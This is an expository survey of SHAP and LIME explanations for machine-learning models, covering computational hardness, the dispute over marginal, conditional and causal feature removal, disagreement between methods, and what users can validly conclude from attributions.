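*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing exact SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. This result shows which models other than the trees used in Tree SHAP allow exact SHAP values in reasonable time. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them can work out the average. Conversely, one can recover the SHAP values by computing the average repeatedly, each time with different probabilities for the features, and solving a set of linear equations.

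The average is easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. For logistic regression it is #P-hard, even though logistic regression is one of the simplest models in use. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to difficult puzzles, which no known method can do in reasonable time for every large case. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns the model's score, the log odds, into a probability. Linear SHAP can explain the score itself exactly and at once. Neural networks built from the same curve are at least as hard to explain as logistic regression.

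Exact computation is much harder when features are dependent and removal is conditional. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it can be hard even when the model only returns one of its inputs. It is also #P-hard when the distribution consists of the rows of a data set, even though finding the average output would then take only one pass through the rows. So no fast algorithm can compute exactly what path-dependent Tree SHAP is meant to compute, unless #P-hard problems can be solved quickly.

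Marginal removal avoids some of this difficulty. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the two kinds of removal across models and distributions. In their results, "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size:

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
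| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | fast | fast if features are independent, otherwise hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard |

If a forest averages its trees' probabilities, one can explain each tree separately, but not if the forest reports only the class with the most votes. For neural networks, exact computation is hard even when a single reference input supplies all the missing values. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) examines exceptions among binarized networks, whose internal values are restricted to two options. Exact SHAP values are feasible if such a network is narrow and has few connections, but limiting the number of layers is not enough.

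These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be easier to explain. They also concern exact values, whereas most users of Kernel SHAP need only good estimates. Even so, Musco and Witter note that it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate of every Shapley value to within a fixed percentage. Their guarantee limits the total error relative to the combined size of all the attributions. The estimate for a feature with a small attribution can therefore be badly wrong, or even have the wrong sign, when the explanation as a whole is accurate.

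## The dispute since 2019 over what it means to remove a feature

A trained model is a formula that needs a value for every input, just as 2a + 3b needs values for both a and b. If a missing income is replaced with zero, the model treats an applicant of unknown income as one with no income. Every SHAP value therefore depends on a rule for filling in the features outside a coalition.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by conditional removal, but Kernel SHAP computes them by marginal removal, which they treated as an approximation. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about which is right. The choice can affect whether a feature gets half the credit for a prediction or none.

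### Four rules and one example

Each rule has its own characteristic function, $f_x(S)$, where $\bar S$ is again the set of missing features.

| Removal | $f_x(S)$ | Source of the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$ | the background data, whatever the known values are |
| Conditional | $E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ | cases that match the known values |
| Single-baseline | $f(x_S,r_{\bar S})$ | one fixed reference input, $r$ |
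| Causal | $E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ | what would follow if someone set the known features to these values |

The $do$ notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality and distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that value. A low barometer reading is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down does not change the weather.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) contains a small example in which the rules for removing a feature produce different results. A model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is therefore ½, and the output for the input being explained, (1, 1), is 1.

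| Removal | Nothing known | Only $x_1$ known | Only $x_2$ known | Both known | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or both share a cause | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

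Marginal and conditional removal differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal removal then draws $x_1$ at random, so the expected output stays at ½ and $x_2$ adds nothing. Under conditional removal, $x_2=1$ implies $x_1=1$, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature is added first gets the whole gain of ½ and the other gets nothing, so each feature averages ¼. Under causal removal, setting $x_2$ to 1 affects $x_1$ only if $x_2$ causes $x_1$.

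Every version in the table applies Shapley's formula correctly, so the proof that Shapley values are unique cannot help anyone choose between them. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) concluded that having so many versions makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models. They also gave an early counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry follows from the other conditions.

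### Compared with what?

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proposes treating an attribution as a comparison. With a single baseline, the attributions explain why the model's output for the input differs from its output for the baseline. Marginal removal makes this comparison with every row of the background data and averages the resulting attributions. In the copied-feature example, half of the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. Compared with (1, 1), there is no difference to explain, so both get 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0, as in the table.

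The background data should therefore fit the question. Merrick and Taly explained why a model gave a rejected loan applicant a default risk of 0.28. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all received attributions of 0.00. But a rejected applicant probably wants a comparison with the accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05. In that comparison, the same three features received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first in both comparisons.

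Averaging over many comparisons can also hide large attributions in the individual comparisons. For a model that predicted 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the hour of the day had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the comparisons, but its average attribution was only 3 rentals because large positive and negative values mostly cancelled. Sampling error added to the problem. With 100 background rows, the estimate of this average was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The SHAP package warned users who supplied more than 100 rows, so samples of this size were probably common.

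Other choices of background produce stranger results. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 rule averages over all possible values, giving each the same probability. When Merrick and Taly used it to explain a model's prediction about one person's income, nearly all the credit (−0.79) went to capital gains. That person had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, but a number drawn evenly from the range of possible gains is almost never zero.

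Even "marginal" has two meanings. Kernel SHAP takes all the missing values from the same background row, while Quantitative Input Influence draws each one separately. Suppose a model multiplies $x_1$ by its copy $x_2$, the features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prediction being explained is for $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Whole rows give a base value of ½ and credit each feature with ¼, whereas separate draws give a base value of ¼ and credit each feature with ⅜.

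Sundararajan and Najmi favoured a single baseline, for which they could prove a proper uniqueness theorem. Its conditions concern the model as well as the game built from it. For instance, changing a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change its attribution, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. The theorem leaves the choice of baseline open, which they saw as useful flexibility. For example, a baseline with the same age as a rejected applicant gives age no credit, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. When no baseline stands out, they suggested averaging over random ones, which is marginal removal again.

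### The case for marginal removal

The most common complaint about conditional removal is that it gives credit to features the model never uses, like the 0.25 for $x_2$. Merrick and Taly illustrated this with an imaginary hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, and ignores how well applicants can lift. For a man who is a good lifter, conditional removal gives gender and lifting 0.05 each, because every good lifter in the data is a man. Marginal removal gives gender 0.10 and lifting 0. An auditor who saw the conditional result would think that the model relied on lifting as much as gender.

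This seems to contradict nullity, the condition that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that nullity still holds for the game, but conditional removal changes the game. Knowing $x_2$ alone now raises the expected output from ½ to 1, so $x_2$ adds something as a player, even though changing it would not affect the model's output.

Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal removal by distinguishing a feature of a real person or object from the number entered into the model. The real features may cause one another, but the entered numbers do not, since one can type in a new income without changing the number in the next box. To find out what an entered number does, one sets it and draws the others from the data without regard to that value. This is exactly the marginal formula, so they concluded that Lundberg and Lee's "approximation" had been the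 right definition all along. They warned that attempts to improve the SHAP software by approximating conditional removal more closely would make it worse. Because the method sets inputs directly, marginal SHAP values are often called "interventional", although the intervention is on the model's inputs and not on the world.

Conditional removal is also fragile when computed directly from a data set. If each of a patient's measurements is precise enough to be unique, any one of them identifies the patient's row, so the first feature in every order gets all the credit. Averaging over the orders then gives every feature the same credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes data set of 442 patients caused this. The model used only three of the ten features, and the other seven got credit even without the noise. Treating similar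 values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values have to be.

Another of their examples shows how badly a reader could misjudge a model. The model is $100x+y$, and the data contain (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. At (1, 0), $y$ gets an attribution of about +16. At (1, 1) it gets about −8, although raising $y$ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1. This happens because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so knowing that $y=0$ raises the expected value of $x$, and knowing that $y=1$ lowers it.

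Sundararajan and Najmi also objected that conditional attributions for a sum of two models need not equal the sum of the separate attributions. That objection fails if every explanation includes the same features. In their example, they explained each model using only the feature it depends on, but explained the sum using both. When both features are included throughout, $y$'s attribution is about 11.25 for one model and 2 for the other, which add up to its attribution of 13.25 for the sum.

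Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of removal on linear models, using artificial data and smartphone measurements, and found smaller errors with marginal removal than with conditional removal. But they used each coefficient times the feature's distance from its average as the correct answer, which is the formula for marginal SHAP values of a linear model. The tests therefore confirm that conditional removal gives different numbers, but don't show that those numbers are wrong.

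### The case for conditional removal

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, held that a coalition's worth should instead be the best guess at the model's output when only some of an applicant's features are known. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest average squared error, and ignoring the known values when filling in the rest throws information away. They argued that Kernel SHAP can therefore be very wrong when features are dependent, even for a linear model, and extended it to estimate the conditional distribution from the data. Like Janzing and colleagues, they ran experiments that favored their own method, measuring accuracy against the conditional SHAP values it was designed to estimate.

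A stronger argument against marginal removal is that it creates unrealistic inputs. Given an image of a handwritten digit, it keeps some pixels and fills in the rest from other digits, which produces an image unlike any the model saw in training. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this "garbage-in-garbage-out". A neural network's output for such an input may be close to arbitrary, but it is still used to calculate the explanation.

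The copied-feature example understates the problem because the model there ignores $x_2$. The model $11x_1-10x_2$ uses both features, but it returns the same outputs as the original on all real data because the two features are always equal. Marginal removal gives $x_1$ a value of 5.5 and $x_2$ a value of −5, because it evaluates the model on inputs like (1, 0), which never occur. Conditional removal still gives 0.25 and 0.25. Frye and colleagues proved that conditional attributions are the same for any two models that agree on the data, while marginal attributions can differ. Someone who favours marginal removal can reply that the second model does respond strongly to both inputs, and that this will matter as soon as the features differ. Both sides are right about the model, but they disagree about whether its behaviour on inputs that never occur in the data belongs in an explanation of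 a real case.

The difference between marginal and conditional removal makes it possible to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict high incomes, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, presumably by inferring sex from other features. The overall importance of sex fell to zero with marginal removal but stayed about the same with conditional removal. A lender could therefore pass an audit based on marginal SHAP values without changing how it treats women.

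In another experiment, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five largest attributions. Marginal removal was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds when there was the most. Conditional removal did far better. Marginal removal mixes values from different points, which breaks the pattern found in normal points and so creates new outliers. This is the best experimental evidence for conditional removal, though it tests whether an explanation identifies what is odd about the point, which may differ from what the detector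 relied on.

Conditional attributions also show which features carry information about the outcome. Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people had used LSD from their use of ten other drugs, then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The credit calculated from the retrained models agreed with the conditional attributions for the original model. The two methods also agree in the example of the copied feature, where retraining gives each feature 0.25 because a model trained on $x_2$ alone would predict $x_1$ perfectly.

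Outside small examples, the conditional distributions are unknown and have to be estimated. Frye and colleagues offered two ways to do this. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features realistically, and the other trains a network to predict the original model's output directly from the known features. Either way, the explanation depends on a second model, which may have its own errors.

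### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found neither rule for removing a feature satisfactory and called the choice a "catch-22". They illustrated the problem with marginal removal using a data set with an added feature, $x_3=x_1x_2$, that is the product of two others. Holding $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed while drawing $x_3$ at random almost always breaks this equation, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates, which has little to do with what it learned.

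Kumar and colleagues objected to conditional removal by showing that the attributions depend on which features one chooses to count. If $x_1$ is the only feature, it gets ½. Adding a copy, $x_2$, reduces that to ¼, and adding a second copy reduces it to ⅙, although the model is unchanged and reads only $x_1$. They point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree because only one of them includes a feature that stands in for race or gender.

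Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that both rules are useful, for different purposes. Marginal attributions are true to the model because they give credit only to inputs the model uses, while conditional attributions are true to the data because they share credit among features that carry the same information. Lundberg and Lee, who co-wrote the paper, no longer treated marginal removal as a mere approximation.

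To test the first half of this claim, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking used marginal SHAP values. This was inevitable because, for a linear model, the marginal SHAP value is exactly the change in log odds from setting a feature to its average. Still, it illustrates why an applicant who wants a different decision from this model needs marginal attributions, since changing $x_2$ in the copied-feature example would not change the prediction.

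Chen, Janizek and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional removal recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal removal, because it also gave credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want those genes included. When they replaced Lasso with elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, marginal removal also reflected the correlations better. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule.

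The distinction settles much of the argument. It favours marginal removal for debugging a model, which is what most people use SHAP for, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues agreed. But unrealistic inputs are still a problem, because a marginal attribution can be true to the model and still mostly describe how the model behaves in situations that never arise.

Reporting the total attribution of features that depend on one another, as Aas and colleagues suggested, avoids part of the problem. In the copied-feature example, the pair gets ½ with marginal, conditional or causal removal. The total doesn't show which of the two features the model uses, but it also doesn't depend on a removal rule that the reader may not know about.

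### Bringing in causes

Conditional removal does not distinguish causes from effects, and marginal removal ignores both. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) wanted explanations closer to how people reason, which is largely in terms of causes. They used the same $do$ notation as Janzing and colleagues, but used it to describe interventions in the world. For example, setting the season to winter lowers the temperature, but setting the temperature does not change the season.

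Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each degree adds 10 rentals and that the average temperature is 11 °C over the year, 5 °C in winter and 14 °C in autumn. On a 13 °C day, the model predicts 20 more rentals than its average for the year, whatever the season.

| Removal | Winter day | Autumn day |
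|---|---|---|
| Marginal | season 0, temperature +20 | season 0, temperature +20 |
| Causal, both orders | season −30, temperature +50 | season +15, temperature +5 |
| Causal, season always first | season −60, temperature +80 | season +30, temperature −10 |

Marginal removal gives both days the same explanation. Causal removal takes into account that 13 °C is warm for winter and slightly cool for autumn. Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct effect, from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, from the feature's influence on other features, which accounts for all of the season's attribution here.

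The last row of the table uses only the order in which causes come before their effects. Frye and colleagues had proposed this restriction in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), combined with conditional removal. It gives full credit to the root cause, much as people often assign blame. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the copied-feature example, $x_2$ gets ½ and $x_1$ gets nothing, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the model reads. These values reasonably describe how the output came about, but they are misleading as a description of the model.

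Heskes and colleagues preferred to keep both orders, partly because a fixed order is too sensitive to causal links that make no difference. For example, a model might return 1 when exactly one of two independent features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of ¼. Adding a causal link of zero strength from the first feature to the second changes the credit under a fixed order to 0 for the first and ½ for the second. With both orders, each feature still gets ¼.

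Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on all of these methods in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. A directed acyclic graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Their method, DAG-SHAP, gives credit to the arrows instead of the features, so it can change what a feature passes along one arrow without changing what it passes along the others. They require attributions to follow causes rather than correlations, to add up to the prediction minus the base value, to give a cause part of the credit for what it and its effects produce together, and to credit each feature only for influence that originates with it. They say no other method meets all four requirements.

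The third requirement deals with the 0 that a fixed order gave to the first feature. The fourth has odder consequences. If $x_1$ is an exact copy of its cause, $x_2$, none of $x_1$'s influence originates with $x_1$, so $x_1$ should get nothing and $x_2$ the full ½, as with a fixed order. Sun and colleagues also criticise ordinary causal removal for setting an effect to its observed value without first setting its cause. This objection seems weak, since an intervention is supposed to override the usual causes.

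Every causal method requires knowledge of what causes what. Heskes and colleagues' method can work with partial knowledge, such as which groups of features come before others, but a wrong causal arrow will still produce a wrong explanation. In the copied-feature example, reversing one arrow moves a quarter of a point from one feature to the other, and no amount of data about $x_1$ and $x_2$ could reveal the mistake. Causal SHAP is easiest to justify where the mechanism is well understood, as with the joints of a robot arm, where researchers later tried it.

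### The dispute in 2026

The dispute has had limited influence on everyday practice. Cickovic and Serafino complained in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that users often overlook the assumption that features are independent. They generated data sets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of features plus noise. They then trained four kinds of model and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods, repeating the process 500 times.

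The rankings of the top ten features matched the true weights almost perfectly when the features were independent. When the features were mildly correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.20, the typical agreement fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and it was sometimes negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten.

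These results are a good reason not to read SHAP values as a list of what drives defaults or prices in the real world, but they are weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes models. Cickovic and Serafino compared the explanations with the weights that generated the data, but a random forest trained on correlated features may weight those features differently. An explanation that reported this correctly would count as an error in their test. Marginal removal also assumes that features are independent only when it is used to approximate conditional removal. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal removal correct in itself, so they don't need that assumption.

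Cickovic and Serafino considered conditional and causal SHAP impractical for routine use, because conditional SHAP requires an estimate of how all the features vary together and causal SHAP requires a causal graph that most projects lack. They recommended explaining groups of related features and directly testing how the output changes in "what if" scenarios.

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey say that a SHAP value is underdetermined if it is reported without its removal rule, and their reporting checklist is meant to prevent this omission. They also suggest that when two methods disagree about a prediction, one should first check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then compare their removal rules and baselines, and then measure the sampling error of each. The methods really disagree only if all of this matches.

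For a reader to interpret a set of SHAP values, the report has to state at least the following:

- the output explained, such as a probability or its log odds, and the base value
- the features that share the credit, including any the model does not use and any groups
- the removal rule, plus the causal graph for causal removal or the method of estimating the distribution for conditional removal
- the baseline or background data, including whom the rows represent and how many there are
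- the algorithm and the size of its sampling error

Without these details, "$x_2$ has a SHAP value of 0.25" could mean that the model uses $x_2$, that $x_2$ is merely correlated with something the model uses, or that $x_2$ causes something the model uses. Someone trying to fix the model would respond differently in each case.

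## What users can and cannot conclude from LIME and SHAP explanations

If an explanation shows −22 points for a short credit history, a lender might conclude that the model uses credit history, that a longer history would raise the score, that the model works sensibly, or that short histories lead to missed payments. One number cannot support all four conclusions. The table briefly states whether LIME and SHAP with marginal removal support each one, ignoring sampling error.

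| Question | LIME weight | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use this feature? | probably, if the weight is clearly not zero | yes, if the value is not zero, but zero settles nothing |
| What would happen if the feature changed? | a rough answer, for the kind of change LIME sampled | a single value does not show this |
| Is the model sound? | can expose a fault but not rule one out | can expose a fault but not rule one out |
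| What causes the outcome in the world? | no answer | no answer |

### When two methods disagree

Many users run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

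Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They used data on loan applicants, criminal defendants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The image regions they ranked came from ready-made object outlines, so there were probably only a few per photograph, which makes agreement easier.

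Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the explanations to stabilize. More likely, the methods disagree because they measure different things. In the earlier linear credit score, the applicant's four years in a job have a gradient of +3 and a SHAP value of −18. Both values are correct, even though they disagree about the sign by the data scientists' standard.

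In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the defendant model and said which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved Kernel SHAP, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tables (23%). Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on a personal rule of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The study was small, but choosing by intuition is worrying because it discards the surprising explanations that could reveal a fault.

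*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This training may well produce models that are easier to explain, but two explanations can agree without either being right for the user's question.

### Features that settle a prediction

A feature that the model uses and that has a nonzero SHAP value may still have played no part in determining a particular prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva made this objection precise with definitions from logic in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

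A two-feature example shows how far relevance and Shapley values can diverge. Suppose a model gives every applicant with a guarantor a score of 60. Applicants without one get 70 if they own a home and 30 if they don't. All four combinations are equally common, so the average is 55. For a homeowner with a guarantor, the guarantor alone guarantees the 60, and owning a home is irrelevant. The Shapley values are:

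| Order | Guarantor | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, then home | +5 | 0 |
| Home, then guarantor | −5 | +10 |
| Average | 0 | +5 |

Home ownership gets all the credit even though it is irrelevant, while the guarantor, which is relevant, gets 0. The arithmetic is right, because homeowners average 65, so learning first that this applicant owns a home raises the expected score. But a user who concluded from the 0 that the guarantor made no difference would be badly wrong, since this applicant would score 70 without one.

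Huang and Marques-Silva work with models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Their first example returns $x_2$ if $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1=0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to guarantee it, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But if all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are −¼, −⅜ and +⅛, so $x_3$ gets a nonzero value, though a smaller one in absolute terms than the others. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a worse case, a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant one has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can also outrank a relevant one in models with more features.

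The proofs are sound, but they count against Shapley values only if the user wants to know about relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva hold that $x_3$ plays no role in the prediction for (1, 0, 1). Yet if $x_1$ changed to 0, the output would become 1, but only because $x_3$ is 1. Someone able to change $x_1$ would want to know about $x_3$. Relevance is also all or nothing. A feature that raises the probability of an outcome from 50% to 99% counts as irrelevant if it never helps to guarantee that outcome.

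For users who want to know what settles a prediction, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different score, computed from all the minimal sufficient sets, which gives zero to irrelevant features and only to them. Another option is to keep Shapley's formula but make a coalition worth 1 if it is sufficient and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so it gets zero by nullity. In the loan example, the guarantor gets 1 and the home gets 0. Both methods take a lot of computation for complex models. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that any score that respects relevance is unlikely to be fast to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly.

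They also report that the SHAP package almost never ranked features in the same order as exact Shapley values. Part of the mismatch may come from the background data, because they calculated the exact values by assuming that every combination of inputs is equally likely.

### What would happen if a feature changed

An applicant who sees a SHAP value of +4 for six years in the same job may expect a seventh year to help. The four models below all give this applicant a score of 64, and each model's score changes linearly between the values shown. The background data are two people, one with 0 years in the same job and one with 10.

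| Years in job | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 68 | 64 | 60 |
| 6 (the applicant) | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 7 | 68 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| 10 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Background average | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| SHAP value | +4 | +4 | +4 | −6 |

With one feature, the SHAP value is the score minus the background average. A seventh year raises the score in model A, lowers it in model B and doesn't change it in model C, but all three have the same SHAP value. Models A and D behave identically between 5 and 7 years, but their SHAP values have opposite signs.

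Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem affects every method that is complete and linear, including marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output, which is Shapley's efficiency condition. Linear here means only that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends on its own function alone.

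The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its actual value, and some background data must lie outside the range of changes that interest the user. Second, the set of possible models must include piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear models.

The proof follows the same steps as the table:

1. Choose two kinds of behaviour near the input that the user wants to tell apart, such as rising and falling.
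2. Build a model for each as a sum of one-feature functions. By linearity and completeness, the feature's attribution is its function's value at the input minus that function's background average.
3. Bend each function outside the range of interest until its average gives the attribution one wants. This leaves the behaviour near the input unchanged.
4. The two models now have the same attribution, so no rule that relies on the attribution can distinguish them.

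Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let its specificity be the chance that it correctly identifies a rising model, and its sensitivity the chance that it correctly identifies a falling one, each measured on the hardest model of its kind. Then

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches ½ + ½. A cleverer rule doesn't help, and neither does considering only tiny changes to the input, because the background average still depends on how the model behaves far from that input.

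This worst-case result leaves open how often SHAP values mislead people about the models they actually use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the average case for a very simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They found that at $x=1$, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time. For example, with $a=1$, $n=2$ and background data in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6, the attribution is −0.6 and the slope is +1. But their proof assumes that $x$ averages zero in the background data, and they don't state this condition in the result. If every background value is 0.8 and $n=2$, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

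They also tested neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks for each. They used the explanations to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

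The first task put SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage. Bilodeau and colleagues took a larger SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature would help, whether the feature was above or below its average. That reading fails even for a linear model, as the −18 for four years in a job shows. The experiment is good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, which they trace to published work on fairness, but weaker evidence about what a careful user could infer. LIME did better, but the version they tested made only small changes to the numbers, so it was much more local than the standard package.

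Users can make a similar mistake with a value near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a rule or doesn't. The inference can still fail, because the effects of a rule that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average out to zero, as the guarantor's did.

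Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again instead. For example, one can enter a 7 to see whether a seventh year would help. Checking many features together takes more work. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms.

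*InstaSHAP* (2025) makes a narrower claim about when SHAP is reliable. It suggests training a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature, on the same data. If the GAM easily matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, users can generally trust SHAP on those data. Otherwise, interactions probably matter too much for one number per feature to capture. Comparing predictions is the safer test, because two models can be equally accurate and work differently. Even if the GAM passes, users can't read a slope from a single SHAP value. Models A to D are all GAMs, because each has only one feature. For such models, plotting a feature's SHAP values over many inputs recovers the whole curve, and users can answer the applicant's question from that curve.

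### Whether the model is sound

One sign that people understand a model is that they can predict what it will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students, who took 39 tests and gave more than 2,100 answers. In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then saw the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again. In the other kind, they predicted how the output would change when an input was edited, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The model was right and wrong equally often, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the true answer.

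| LIME explanations | Accuracy before, all methods | Change with LIME | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables (predicting high income) | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Text (film reviews) | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement on tabular data, because the four other methods in the study raised accuracy there by only 0.3 to 5.3 points. The improvement might be due to chance, since the study made ten such comparisons, and if no method worked, at least one result this strong would still appear about one time in eight. The study did not test SHAP.

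LIME estimates the effect of deleting words, which can be very different from the effect of replacing them. In one of the failures, the model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Replacing "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid" made the rating negative. All three original words were among the five words in LIME's explanation, but each had a weight below 0.04, so nothing in the explanation suggested that the prediction would flip.

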